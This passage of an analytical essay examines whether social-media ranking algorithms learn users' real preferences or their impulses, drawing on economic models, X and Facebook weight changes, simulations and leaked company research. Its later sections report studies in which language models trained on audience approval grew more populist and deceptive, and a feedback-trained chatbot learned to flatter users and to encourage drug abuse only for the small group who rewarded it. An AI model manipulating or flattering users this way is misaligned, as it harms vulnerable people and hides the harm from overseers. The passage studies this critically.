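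Testing Russell's claim about a deployed system would require comparing rankers as well as users. YouTube, for example, could train two copies of its system on the same data, one with its normal γ and one with γ set to 0, and look for videos that only the first copy recommends. If those videos get fewer clicks at first, but the people who see them go on to watch more than similar viewers who don't, then recommending them increases viewing after a delay. The company would then have to find out whether the cause was a good series or a change in the viewers. Kasirzadeh and Evans's centrist suggests a further check, since a system that manipulates people should leave alone the people it can't change.

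Unchanged opinions wouldn't prove that a system hasn't learned to change its users, either. The system is rewarded for clicks or satisfaction, and changing people's habits can raise these just as changing their beliefs can. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, recommendations changed what people watched while their opinions stayed almost the same. A system that optimises for long-term reward could learn to get people to subscribe to a channel that posts every day, and surveys of their political attitudes wouldn't detect the change.

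## Whether the system learns preferences or reactions

A platform can record that someone watched a video to the end, but not whether they were glad they did. Much of the popular claim that feed algorithms learn human preferences without being programmed to is still true. X's model uses records of what people liked, replied to and skipped to infer that one user likes cats and another reacts to insults, without an engineer specifying either.

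Strictly speaking, the system infers probabilities, such as a 3 per cent chance that this user will reply to this post. A preference for cats is easy to infer from a high chance that the cat lover will like a post about them. Replies to insults are harder to interpret. The person who answers them may enjoy quarrels, or he may reply because he is angry and later wish the post had never appeared. If he replies equally often in both cases, the system predicts the same probability and ranks the post in the same place in his feed.

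### The case for trusting behaviour

Economists have good reasons to infer preferences from behaviour, an idea Paul Samuelson set out in 1938 that became known as revealed preference. If a shopper buys apples when she could have had pears for the same money, she has shown that she prefers apples, and nobody needs to know what she was thinking. As long as her choices are consistent, an economist can use them to predict what she will buy and to judge which options leave her better off.

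The alternative is to ask people what they want, but they don't have to act on their answers. Someone may say in a survey that she wants documentaries because she would like to be that kind of person, or would like the interviewer to think she is. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) criticise both methods and agree that people often don't state what they really want. They give the example of Netflix, which once held a competition to predict customers' ratings of DVDs but later found engagement, and eventually customer retention, more useful for its business.

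Clegg's defence of Facebook relies on similar reasoning, since he treats what people do on the platform as an exercise of their agency. But this reasoning fits a shop better than a feed, because a shopper compares two things she can see, while a feed user responds to one post without seeing what would have replaced it. When a user replies to an insult, the reply shows that he preferred answering to scrolling on once the insult was on his screen, but not that he prefers a feed with insults to one without them.

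An economist could accept this and ask for a better test that lets people choose between whole feeds. X offers that choice, and about a quarter of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had picked the chronological feed before the experiment began. That suggests most people like the ranked feed well enough, though some may never have looked at the setting.

Clicks can even be a sign that a system is failing its users. Gorman and Armstrong describe a field experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which some clicks came from people who were having trouble finding what they wanted. A system that maximised clicks would have made their search longer.

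### Two selves, one user

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that revealed preference can mislead even a platform that only wants its users to be happy. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, even though the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

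In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self reacts only to the item just seen. If that item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one automatically. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to open the app, allowing for the chance that the impulsive self will keep the user there too long.

Four numbers describe the situation. Each item is worth v to the reflective self while its interest lasts, and the same time spent elsewhere would be worth W. After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability q. Each item hooks the impulsive self with probability p. If the user opens the app, then on average

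items viewed = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the time when the user wants to be there. The second covers the overrun, when the reflective self wants to stop and loses W with each additional item.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8. The user then wants five items on average, and each is worth 1 more than the alternative. The platform now makes its content harder to stop watching, without making it any better:

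| Chance that an item hooks the impulsive self | Items viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Viewing doubles while the value to the user falls to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the platform can change only p, the setting that maximises viewing leaves the user no better off than if the app didn't exist. If the platform pushes p any further, the reflective self stops opening the app. From the platform's side, engagement rises steadily until the user suddenly quits, a pattern they compare to heavy users announcing that they are deleting their accounts.

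More engagement can also be good for the user. If better content raised q from 0.8 to 0.875 and nothing hooked the impulsive self, the user would view eight items and get a value of 8. In the third row of the table, the user gets a value of only 2 from the same number of items. The platform observes an average of eight items viewed in both cases.

Tempting content may also be more enjoyable. If v rose with p, from 2 at p = 0 to 2.4 at p = 0.5, the value the user gets would increase from 5 to 6. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore don't recommend removing everything that appeals to impulse. They show that maximising engagement serves users nearly as well as possible if no content is very hard to stop watching and all of it is about equally valuable. A feed that mixes a friend's wedding photos with strangers' insults probably fails the second condition.

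The model explains why people regret staying up too late watching kitten videos as well as why they regret reading posts that make them angry. It doesn't explain why political feeds in particular turn hostile. The evidence about replies and out-groups is more useful for that. The model also treats what users want on reflection as their real preferences, which is a reasonable assumption, but no record of clicks could confirm it.

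### Why more data doesn't separate wants from weaknesses

Gorman and Armstrong simulated a recommender that picks one video a day from 1,000 and scores a point if the user watches it to the end. Five features of each video, such as its genre and story, relate to what the user enjoys. Another five, such as cliffhangers, relate to the user's irrationalities, meaning the tricks that work on this person. Let D be the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and E the distance between the video and the user's irrationalities. Then

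chance of watching to the end = exp(−D² − E²)

benefit to the user from watching = 10 − 100D²

A benefit of zero means the user would have done equally well spending the time on something else. E doesn't appear in the second line because a well-placed cliffhanger keeps people watching without benefiting them.

A recommender that had both sets of the user's numbers got people to finish about 77 per cent of its videos, with an average benefit of −2.4. Another always picked the video the user would enjoy most. People finished only 46 per cent of those, but their average benefit was about +3. Two example videos, with distances invented to match these averages, show how this can happen. The first, with D² = 0.07 and E² = 0.70, has a 46 per cent chance of being watched to the end and a benefit of 3. The second, with D² = 0.124 and E² = 0.137, suits the user less but has a 77 per cent chance because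 its tricks fit the user much more closely.

The negative benefit depends on the 10 in the formula, which Gorman and Armstrong chose. With 15 instead, both recommenders would do the user some good, but the gap between them would still be about 5.4.

Three other recommenders started with less information and learned from what people watched. The one that started with only the user's preferences offered better videos at first, then worse ones as it learned to exploit the user's irrationalities. The one that started with only the irrationalities improved as it learned the preferences. With the one that started with neither, the user finished fewer than 40 per cent of viewings at first, and that share then rose. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for a system to have information about people's irrationalities than about their values. Their simulation supports this for the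 early period, but in the long run all three recommenders moved towards the same behaviour because they had the same objective.

None of them had any reason to distinguish the user's wants from the user's weaknesses. D and E enter the first formula in the same way, so a closer match on either raises the chance of a full viewing. The distinction exists only in the second formula, which the recommender has no access to.

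An earlier proof shows that longer observation wouldn't have helped. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who can already predict everything a person will do. Behaviour comes from what the person wants together with the way they turn wants into actions, and many combinations produce the same behaviour. Take a man who answers every insult he sees:

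- He wants quarrels and acts sensibly to get them.
- He wants peace and reliably does the opposite of what would bring it.
- He wants nothing in particular and replies by reflex.

All three descriptions predict the same replies to the same posts, so recording more of his replies cannot show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do in such cases, fails here. The second description is the first with both parts reversed, so it is hardly any longer. A realistic account, in which he enjoys some arguments, regrets most of them and has less self-control late at night, is longer than any of the three, so choosing the simplest explanation would eliminate it first. This part of the argument is less formal than the rest, because the length of a description depends on the language used to write it.

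Preferences are still knowable despite this result. People routinely infer what others want, with the help of assumptions they rarely notice. In Gorman and Armstrong's example, observers assume that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is angry and isn't having a good time. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and show that a system can't get them from behaviour alone, so somebody has to supply them.

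### What people choose when asked

One way to learn users' preferences is to ask them what they want to see. Milli and colleagues did this tweet by tweet and found that people wanted fewer of the political tweets Twitter's ranker chose for them. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, asked about broad values instead. A language model scored posts from people's own X feeds on the 19 basic values that Epstein and colleagues also used, such as caring, tradition and pleasure. Users gave each value a weight between −1 and 1. For each post, the system multiplied each value's score by its weight and added the results. X's own formula does the same with predicted actions instead of values.

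Forty-seven people could adjust all 19 weights, which produced 188 reordered feeds. The researchers compared each with X's order using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.06, which means the value ranking and X's ranking put a pair of posts in the same order about 53 per cent of the time. Pleasure and novelty were the strongest values in X's feeds, while users' settings mostly moved up posts about caring for others and thinking independently.

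Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. The near-zero tau is weak evidence for this by itself, since alphabetical order would also produce one. The result is more interesting because people could often tell their own feed from X's. Those who had changed more than one weight did so in 61.5 per cent of trials, and those who had changed a single weight in 72.6 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The study lasted one session and didn't test whether anyone would keep using such a feed. X's ranker had also chosen all the posts, so the value rankings could only rearrange posts already selected for engagement.

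In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), Americans aged 18 to 24 had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and respond as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to posts from reliable sources but didn't engage with such posts more.

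The researchers interviewed 20 people who showed this gap, which they defined as engaging with a low-quality post but then giving that kind of content one coin or none. By their counts, 34 of the 38 people who reached this test met the definition. The definition is broad, though, because splitting ten coins evenly over eight posts would give each post only 1.25 coins.

In the interviews, each person built a news feed for an imaginary user, such as a young conservative or an undecided 18-year-old. Their feeds matched a ranking by total engagement even less than random feeds did. They moved up accurate and balanced posts and removed ones that seemed biased or conspiratorial. One participant said that liking a single conspiracy post had brought many more. These young adults clearly distinguished what people react to from what a feed ought to show. But they were choosing for someone else, with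 a researcher watching, so their feeds may reflect their idea of good editing more than what they would read themselves.

### What it takes to steer a feed

A user who dislikes what the ranker has inferred can try to correct it by behaving differently. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates how patient such a user has to be for this to work. The paper models the user as having a reflective self, which decides whether to engage with a recommendation, and an impulsive self, which decides for how long.

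One of Shirali's examples is a listener who wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose a calm recommendation is worth 10 to her and one of the singer's songs is worth 8, but the singer keeps her listening twice as long. A platform that maximises listening time will play the singer. To change this, she has to refuse the singer's songs, losing 8 each time, so that the system can tell she isn't one of the singer's contented fans. If those fans are numerous enough to determine what the system plays by default, refusing pays only if she looks ahead by more than

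10 ÷ (10 − 8) = 5 recommendations

If the singer's songs were worth 9 to her, she would have to look ahead by more than 10. The better the tempting option, the more patience it takes to turn it down. A listener who is too impatient ends up with the singer's songs, even though she could have trained the system to play something else.

A small button that signals disinterest makes this easier, even if pressing it is a nuisance. Suppose each press costs her 1. She can now tell the system what she wants while still playing the singer a little under half the time, and the threshold drops to

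[10 − (8 × 0.5 − 1)] ÷ (10 − 8) = 3.5 recommendations

The button works because it lets a user object to an item and still consume it. Without it, she can object only by giving up something she partly enjoys. Someone who answers insults, for example, would have to leave the insult unanswered. Shirali's calculation assumes that people know what each item is worth to them and that the platform can work out their strategies, so its thresholds are illustrations rather than estimates.

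Real users often don't press the buttons they have. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that tries to do more of this work for them. People write down what they want to see more of or avoid. While they scroll, the extension asks whether particular videos fit those preferences, and it suggests a new preference when their behaviour hints at one. If wanted videos become scarce, it plays and likes such videos in a background tab to influence YouTube's recommendations. It can also insert or remove videos directly.

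Fifteen people took part for ten days, eight with Compass and seven with a simpler version that they had to operate themselves from a separate page. Content that participants wanted made up 49.3 per cent of the feed with Compass and 20.3 per cent with the simpler version. The Compass group revised their preferences an average of 11.5 times each. The other group made one revision in total, and one of its members forgot that the tool existed.

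Compass users also said their time was better spent, but the difference could easily be chance, and Barua and colleagues call their results suggestive. They recruited participants mostly through personal contacts, and the participants' preferences were mainly about topics, like Beatles history or New York restaurants. Compass did not significantly reduce how often videos people wanted to avoid appeared, so the trial provides little evidence that such a tool would reduce provocative content.

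### Echo chambers and ideals nobody lives by

People whose feeds follow their stated preferences may ask mostly for views they already agree with. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues raise this worry about their own system and suggest limiting how far a user can turn any value up or down. Milli and colleagues' results partly support the worry, since the feed they rebuilt from people's answers contained fewer tweets by political opponents. But the feeds in Kim and colleagues' interviews were about as politically mixed as the engagement ranking, and several people deliberately put opposing sources side by side. The two results may differ because it is easier to design a balanced feed for an imaginary person than to read one yourself. Compass didn't make feeds less varied, but that measure covered content in general, not political views.

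The other worry is that people's stated wishes describe an ideal they don't live up to. Some people don't even state their ideal. In Kim and colleagues' study, two of the 20 participants deliberately built the feed a company would want, and one explained that the goal was to keep people on the site. Keeping up good intentions also takes effort. In *BONSAI* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026), 15 Bluesky users built feeds by describing in plain language what they wanted. They felt more in control and found new and relevant posts, but some struggled with the effort, and their comments pointed towards a mixture of chosen and engagement-based ranking.

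Compass offers some evidence that people do watch what they say they want. Videos that matched users' stated wishes made up 49.3 per cent of the Compass feed and 58.7 per cent of viewing time. Based on these averages, people watched a matching video for roughly one and a half times as long as any other. With the simpler version, matching videos took up almost equal shares of the feed (20.3 per cent) and of viewing time (21.0 per cent). If people hadn't meant what they said, they should have skipped the matching videos.

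Barua and colleagues distinguish preferences people can state on demand from reflective preferences, which people form over time by considering their goals and how they want to spend their attention. Compass prompts this reflection while people watch, so someone who asks for documentaries but skips every one can notice this and revise the request. This addresses the economist's complaint that stating a preference commits people to nothing better than a survey does, because it takes account of both what people do and what they say they want.

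### Where the preference comes in

A ranker learns something close to preferences in Samuelson's sense, where a preference is just a consistent pattern in what someone chooses, and nobody has to program them in. It learns how a particular person tends to respond to a particular kind of post, which is enough to fill one user's feed with cats and another's with insults.

A preference, in the everyday sense, is what someone would want on reflection, and the ranker learns only something correlated with that. The correlation is probably strong for cat photos, which people like and rarely argue about, and weaker for posts that score highly because of angry replies. No amount of engagement data is enough to measure how strong it is.

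People at the company supply the missing step when they decide how much each response should count. X gives a predicted reply a weight of 5, which treats replying as a sign that the user should see the post, and gives "not interested" a weight of −43.2, which treats that button as a sign that the user shouldn't. These are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and engineers wrote them into a settings file. Phoenix learned on its own that a certain user answers insults, but not that he wants them.

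## Whether provocation is an emergent property of the objective

A traffic jam forms without any driver wanting one. Planners can often predict where it will form, and sometimes they can get rid of it by retiming a traffic light. People describe both traffic jams and angry feeds as emergent, which can mean at least three things:

- Unwritten: nobody put a rule in the code that tells the system to favour provocation.
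- Unforeseen: the designers didn't expect the system to favour it.
- Unavoidable: any system built to increase engagement will favour it, whatever the learning method, the weights or the users.

No rule calls for a traffic jam, but people can foresee and prevent one. With feeds, people often argue that provocation is unprogrammed, unforeseen or unavoidable, and then conclude that it is one of the others. A company that calls outrage an unintended side effect is claiming that nobody foresaw it, while a critic who says engagement ranking must end in outrage is claiming that it is unavoidable. The popular explanation, in which a system with no information about people learns to provoke them, requires only that nobody programmed the provocation.

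Ruofan Ding, who helped build TikTok's recommendation engine from 2020 to 2024, told the BBC, in an article that MyJoyOnline republished, "To us, all the content is just an ID, a different number." Engineers who work this way can't write a rule about anger, because they don't look at what the posts contain.

Researchers can test whether provocation is unavoidable by changing one part of the system and checking whether the feed still favours provocative content. They need the companies' internal records to find out whether the companies foresaw it.

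### Changing the weights

In 2016 Facebook added five reactions to its like button: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". From 2017 its ranker counted each of these as five likes, according to The Washington Post's *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'* (2021). The company theorized that posts with many reactions kept people on the site. Facebook is a partial exception to the idea that nobody programmed feeds to favour provocation, because somebody chose to give the angry reaction extra weight, although nobody wrote a rule to make people angry.

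Suppose a like counts for one point and an emoji reaction for five. A holiday photo with 100 likes and 10 "love" reactions scores 100 + 50 = 150, while a political post with 40 likes and 30 "angry" reactions scores 40 + 150 = 190. Facebook later set the weight of "angry" to zero, reportedly without losing engagement. The political post would then score 40 against the photo's 150, even though it made just as many people angry as before.

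If engagement really didn't fall, the weight of 5 was a poor guess about how to increase engagement, and the objective didn't require that weight. But a small fall would have been easy to miss. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop where people from seven platforms compared their experience. It reports that companies struggle to work out how each weight affects whether people keep using a platform, because this takes many large experiments over long periods.

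Even with one weight removed, anger can still raise a post's score, because angry people also comment and share. In 2021 Facebook stopped ranking political posts higher for predicted comments and shares, according to an internal statement that Cunningham and colleagues quote. Two other platforms at the workshop said they also modified their ranking for political and health content. Such a change requires someone to write a rule about politics, which the original formula didn't need.

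On 13 July 2026 Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, announced a "small tweak" that would show people's posts to more of their mutuals, the people they follow who follow them back. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) reports that he said the algorithm had been missing this data, which made the replies feel like a "battleground" full of strangers.

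Five weeks later, Bier, who had by then left the job, responded to Epstein and colleagues' study of users' values and described a much bigger effect. In a post quoted by 404 Media, he said the reply prediction had been the largest contributor to ragebait (posts written to make people angry), and that X had known angry replies were causing people to see more of it. By his account, X then boosted the reply prediction 15-fold for friends' posts, which cut ragebait by about 90 per cent.

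The boost can lift a friend's post above an insult without lowering the insult's score, though it would also raise an insult posted by a friend. Under X's August weights, the insult in the earlier example scored 0.17. A friend's post with a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply would score 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 at the ordinary reply weight of 5. At the weight of 20 that X gives replies to mutuals' original posts, it would score 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25, which is higher than the insult's score.

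These published weights confirm that X boosts friends' posts, but 20 is four times 5, not fifteen times. Bier may have described the difference of 15 as a multiple.

The only evidence for the drop in ragebait is Bier's statement, which gave no definition of ragebait and no counts. Epstein and colleagues collected their data in autumn 2024, long before the change, so their results can't test it. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* expresses doubt, adding "My feed suggests otherwise", but one person's feed is weak evidence too. Repeating the 2024 study now could show whether the posts X amplifies still clash with people's values. If Bier is even roughly right, X removed most of its ragebait by changing how much one kind of response counts, while still ranking for engagement.

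Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), in *Ranking for Engagement*, offer a mathematical model of why such weights matter. In their model, a platform ranks news items by popularity:

popularity = clicks + η × highlights

A highlight is a like or a share, and η is the weight the platform gives it. People tend to click on items from their own side and on items near the top. They highlight only items close to their own opinion, and people with extreme opinions do so more readily.

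In an invented example, a moderate article gets 100 clicks and 5 highlights, and an extreme one gets 70 clicks and 20 highlights. If η is the weight on each highlight, their popularity scores are 100 + 5η and 70 + 20η, so the extreme article ranks higher when η is above 2. The higher position then brings it more clicks, which extends its lead. Germano and colleagues find that raising η increases engagement, but also increases polarisation and pushes accurate items down the ranking.

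This result depends on the users as well as on η. If moderates highlighted articles as readily as extremists do, the same weight should favour the centre, where most of the model's users are. So the model gives a reason to expect extreme content on a platform where extremists are the keenest to share, but it doesn't show that engagement ranking produces such content everywhere.

Germano and colleagues also looked for the effect in Facebook's "Meaningful Social Interactions" update of early 2018, which gave shares and reactions more weight. Using surveys from Italy and the United States, they compared people who got political information from the internet, particularly Facebook, with people who didn't. After the update, the internet users became more likely to hold extreme positions and more hostile to the other side, relative to everyone else. People chose where to get their news, so something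 other than the update may have caused the difference. The update also reduced the weight of reactions from people who weren't the user's friends, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of η.

### Changing the objective

Companies have several objectives at once. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish company-wide goals, such as the number of daily users, from team goals, which companies measure over six to twelve months. Companies use other measures to decide whether to launch a change, usually after a test of one or two weeks, and the ranking formula uses predicted clicks and replies. The same content can help with one of these objectives and harm another.

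YouTube lowered the scores of trashy, tabloid-style videos. Three weeks later, people were watching 0.5 per cent less. By three months, viewing had recovered and was higher than among users without the change. A company that judged the change by a two-week test would probably have dropped it.

Facebook ran the opposite experiment. For a random group of users, it removed some quality measures from the ranking, mainly those against clickbait and pages that exist to show advertisements. After one month these users were more active by most metrics, viewing about 0.4 per cent more posts. After two years they were less active than other users.

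In both cases, low-quality content raised engagement for a few weeks and lowered it later. A company that pursues engagement therefore has a reason to remove such content, if it waits long enough to see the benefit. But these experiments concerned trashy videos and clickbait, and people may not tire of political anger in the same way.

Another Facebook test bears more directly on provocation. The company trained a model on people's use of the small "X" that dismisses a post, and used its predictions of dislike in ranking posts. This reduced "viral inflammatory content" by 8 to 10 per cent, and people rated posts 3.3 per cent higher on whether they were worth their time. People rarely use such buttons (Facebook found that they used negative reactions about 0.5 per cent as often as positive ones), so a ranker needs a model to estimate which posts everyone else would have dismissed.

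Surveys could supply a similar signal, but models predict people's answers poorly. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means its model accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation. Several platforms also found that the same model performed differently on different content, such as cats and politics. A platform that wants to know which political posts people are glad to have seen may have to ask them about political posts specifically.

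Dropping engagement from the ranking altogether reduces how much people use a platform. In the 2020 experiment with Meta, people with chronological feeds spent 20 per cent less time on Facebook and 10 per cent less on Instagram over three months. A group that Twitter had kept on chronological feeds since 2016 saw about 38 per cent fewer posts a day. Cunningham and colleagues therefore recommend adding surveys and quality measures to engagement predictions instead of replacing them. Platforms at the workshop reported that some survey predictions are associated with people staying longer, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

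Results from Brady and colleagues' Bluesky experiment and Stray and colleagues' alternative rankers suggest that a milder feed can reduce engagement somewhat or not at all, depending on the platform and on what replaces the provocative posts.

Germano and colleagues suggest changing the platform's incentives with a tax on each like or share. In their model, a platform that pays this tax chooses a lower η, which reduces misinformation and polarisation. A government could set different rates for politics and entertainment. The platform would still learn from its users' behaviour, but it would gain less from likes and shares, the actions that extremists take most readily.

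### What ranking teaches people who post

Most experiments on ranking change some users' feeds while everyone else goes on posting as before. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that these experiments miss an important effect. Ranking rewards some messages, people learn from this which posts will spread, and the posts available to everyone gradually change. He thinks this is why ranked feeds can harm public debate even if experiments find little change in individual users' opinions.

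Clementson's article is a commentary, but Facebook's internal research gives some support to its central idea. In 2019 a Facebook analysis found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular American pages and groups for Christians, African Americans and Native Americans. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the people running them mainly copied posts that had already done well. They didn't need political opinions to learn which posts worked. Another internal study, quoted in an article republished by MyJoyOnline, concluded that Facebook's engagement-based algorithm tended to "reward negativity" and let publishers profit at the expense of their audience's wellbeing.

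Munger had already argued that creators learn from view counts even without a ranker. Ranking changes what they learn. On a chronological feed, an insult gets responses from the author's followers. A ranker that promotes the insult can bring responses from thousands of strangers, so the author sees a much bigger difference between the responses to insults and to calm posts.

The effect of a weight is harder to measure because posters adapt to it. If X lowered the reply weight for 1 per cent of its users, posters would hardly notice, and those users would still see posts written for the old weights. If X lowered it for everyone, people who post for attention might try something else, and provocation could keep falling for months. It could also stay high for a while because posters had built an audience that expects insults. To measure the full effect, X would have to change the weight for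 an entire country or language and track what people write as well as what the feed shows.

### Removing the ranker

If provocation comes only from ranking, a network without a ranker should be free of it. This is hard to test on people, because a company would have to rebuild its platform and wait for new habits to form. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, instead simulated such a network, using the language model GPT-4o-mini to play 500 users. Each user had a persona, a written description based on a respondent to a large American election survey. In each of 10,000 steps, one user saw a feed of ten posts and some news headlines, and the model decided what the user would post, repost or follow.

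The simulated users mostly followed others from their own party. The network scored −0.84 on a scale where −1 means users follow only their own side and 0 means they follow both sides equally, so about 92 per cent of follows were within a party. One tenth of the posts received 90 per cent of the reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation was 0.11, which accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in follower counts.

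Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms. However, half of each feed in the basic version consisted of strangers' posts that other users had reposted heavily, which is a simple form of engagement ranking. They removed this ranking in only one version, which showed strangers' posts newest first. In that version, attention was spread more evenly, and the most-followed user had 56 followers on average instead of 203. The network remained just as divided, and the link between a user's partisanship and influence became stronger.

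They suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when no algorithm filters the feed. The reason could also be statistical. In the basic version, a post that gets a few early reposts by luck goes on to get many more, which hides much of the effect of partisanship. Luck matters less without the ranker, so the correlation would be higher even if the preference for partisan users stayed the same.

*From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026), a later study of the same simulated platform, found that much of the division comes from how researchers write the personas. The study kept the platform fixed and removed up to three kinds of statement from the personas: lists of people and groups the user loves or hates, the user's party, and how the user voted in 2020. The personas still included an ideology, such as "slightly liberal", and a list of problems the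 user considered important.

When all the statements were included, users from different parties hardly followed each other. When they were removed, ties between parties approached the level in real Twitter networks. In one such network, of American legislators, 21.5 per cent of connections crossed party lines. Removing the statements only from users' public biographies made little difference, so the division came mainly from the private instructions to the model. Adding non-political interests to the personas didn't reduce the division.

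Michailidis and colleagues suspect that the model treats every survey answer as an instruction to follow all the time. A person who tells a pollster she dislikes the other party may rarely think about it, but a simulated user with that answer in its persona may apply it to every post. None of their versions matched real networks on every measure. The second study is a particularly useful correction to the first because Törnberg worked on both.

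Language models can also understate conflict. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, notes that models trained to be safe and helpful often drift towards agreement when they simulate arguments on social media. The blogger ncase suggests that the model in Larooij and Törnberg's simulation may reproduce the polarisation in its training data or may be friendlier than real users, and that small errors of either kind can build up over many rounds.

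ncase points out that Tumblr and 4chan were full of extremism in the early 2010s, even though neither had a feed ranked by an algorithm. These examples don't show how much worse a ranker would have made these sites, but together with the simulation they suggest that ranking isn't the only source of provocation. What people want to share, whom they follow and how easily they can repost something also matter.

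### Changing the learner

If provocation is unavoidable, different learning systems with the same objective should arrive at it. El and Zou (2025) tested something similar in *Moloch's Bargain* by training two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win an audience's approval. In one task, a model wrote two posts about a news article, and 20 simulated readers with different personas chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the winning posts. A second version of the training also taught the model to predict what the readers thought of each post. The other tasks, writing election messages and sales pitches, used the same method.

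GPT-4o, a larger language model, then checked new messages for harmful content. The table shows the percentage of messages it flagged before and after the second version of the training:

| Flagged content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populist rhetoric in election messages | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
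| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Disinformation rose by 188.6 per cent in Qwen's posts after training but fell by 28.9 per cent in Llama's, although both models had the same task and the same kind of audience. Both also became better at winning readers, with Qwen's posts beating those of its untrained version about 57.5 per cent of the time and Llama's about 52.4 per cent. Seeking approval therefore doesn't necessarily increase this type of disinformation. Llama started with much more of it than Qwen and both ended at similar levels, so the training may have moved them towards whatever these readers preferred.

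Populist rhetoric is closer to provocation, and it rose in both models, by 12 per cent for Qwen and 8.5 per cent for Llama. These increases were modest, but they appeared despite instructions to stay truthful and keep to the facts provided. Before training, one election message called the candidate a defender of the Constitution, while after training, a message for the same candidate attacked "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution".

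The readers were also simulated, by GPT-4o-mini. El and Zou checked the results with real people only for sales, where participants preferred the trained Llama's product description in 520 of 925 comparisons. Nobody has shown that human voters would reward the same attacks on the left. A model's choices between election messages could also reflect how such messages usually sound in its training text.

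Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The chatbot already had safety training and rarely behaved badly at first. In one set of conversations, users wanted support for a harmful habit, such as drug abuse, and gave better ratings when they got it. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging the habit.

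The researchers then made most users reward good advice instead. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from descriptions in the conversation and gave that encouragement only to them. This is a more troubling version of the two-label program with separate tallies, because an average over all users would hardly show harm confined to 2 per cent of them.

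The researchers wrote the instructions that determined the users' ratings, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from such ratings but doesn't measure how often real people give them. Preliminary tests with another training method gave similar results. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to arise with any method that searches well enough, because the fault lies in the feedback. Adding safety examples to training had little effect. Filtering out problematic conversations helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

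In these experiments, the chatbot learned to please users rather than provoke them. When users asked about politics, it learned to agree strongly with whatever views they seemed to hold, even extreme ones. An angry reply does not raise a private chatbot's reward, because its users show disapproval with a thumbs-down, but it can raise a post's score on a feed that counts replies. The same learning method can therefore produce flattery or insults, depending on which responses count as success.

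Unlike a ranker, El and Zou's models wrote the posts themselves, so they are more like a person who studies the audience before posting. If people start using such models to write their posts, those people could learn much faster which posts spread than they would by watching their own view counts.

### What the companies knew

Facebook's staff saw early on that the reactions might cause problems. According to The Washington Post, an employee warned that favouring "controversial" posts, including those that made people angry, could "inadvertently" let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. A colleague replied, "It's possible." In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

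Other internal research supported this. In a 2018 post quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, Zuckerberg wrote that people respond more to borderline content "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". A 2020 analysis found that the posts with the widest reach, especially the top 1 or 2 per cent, were more likely than average to be called "bad for the world" by users. So by 2020 Facebook had evidence that its ranking favoured posts many users disliked.

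In March 2026 Marianna Spring and Mike Radford of the BBC reported on more internal documents and interviews with more than a dozen whistleblowers and insiders from Meta and TikTok. Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher at Meta, gave the BBC dozens of documents. According to one study, sensitive posts draw a disproportionate response, particularly if they outrage people, and "our algorithms presume that users like that content and want more of it". Whoever wrote this understood that the ranker would treat reactions as preferences even when they weren't.

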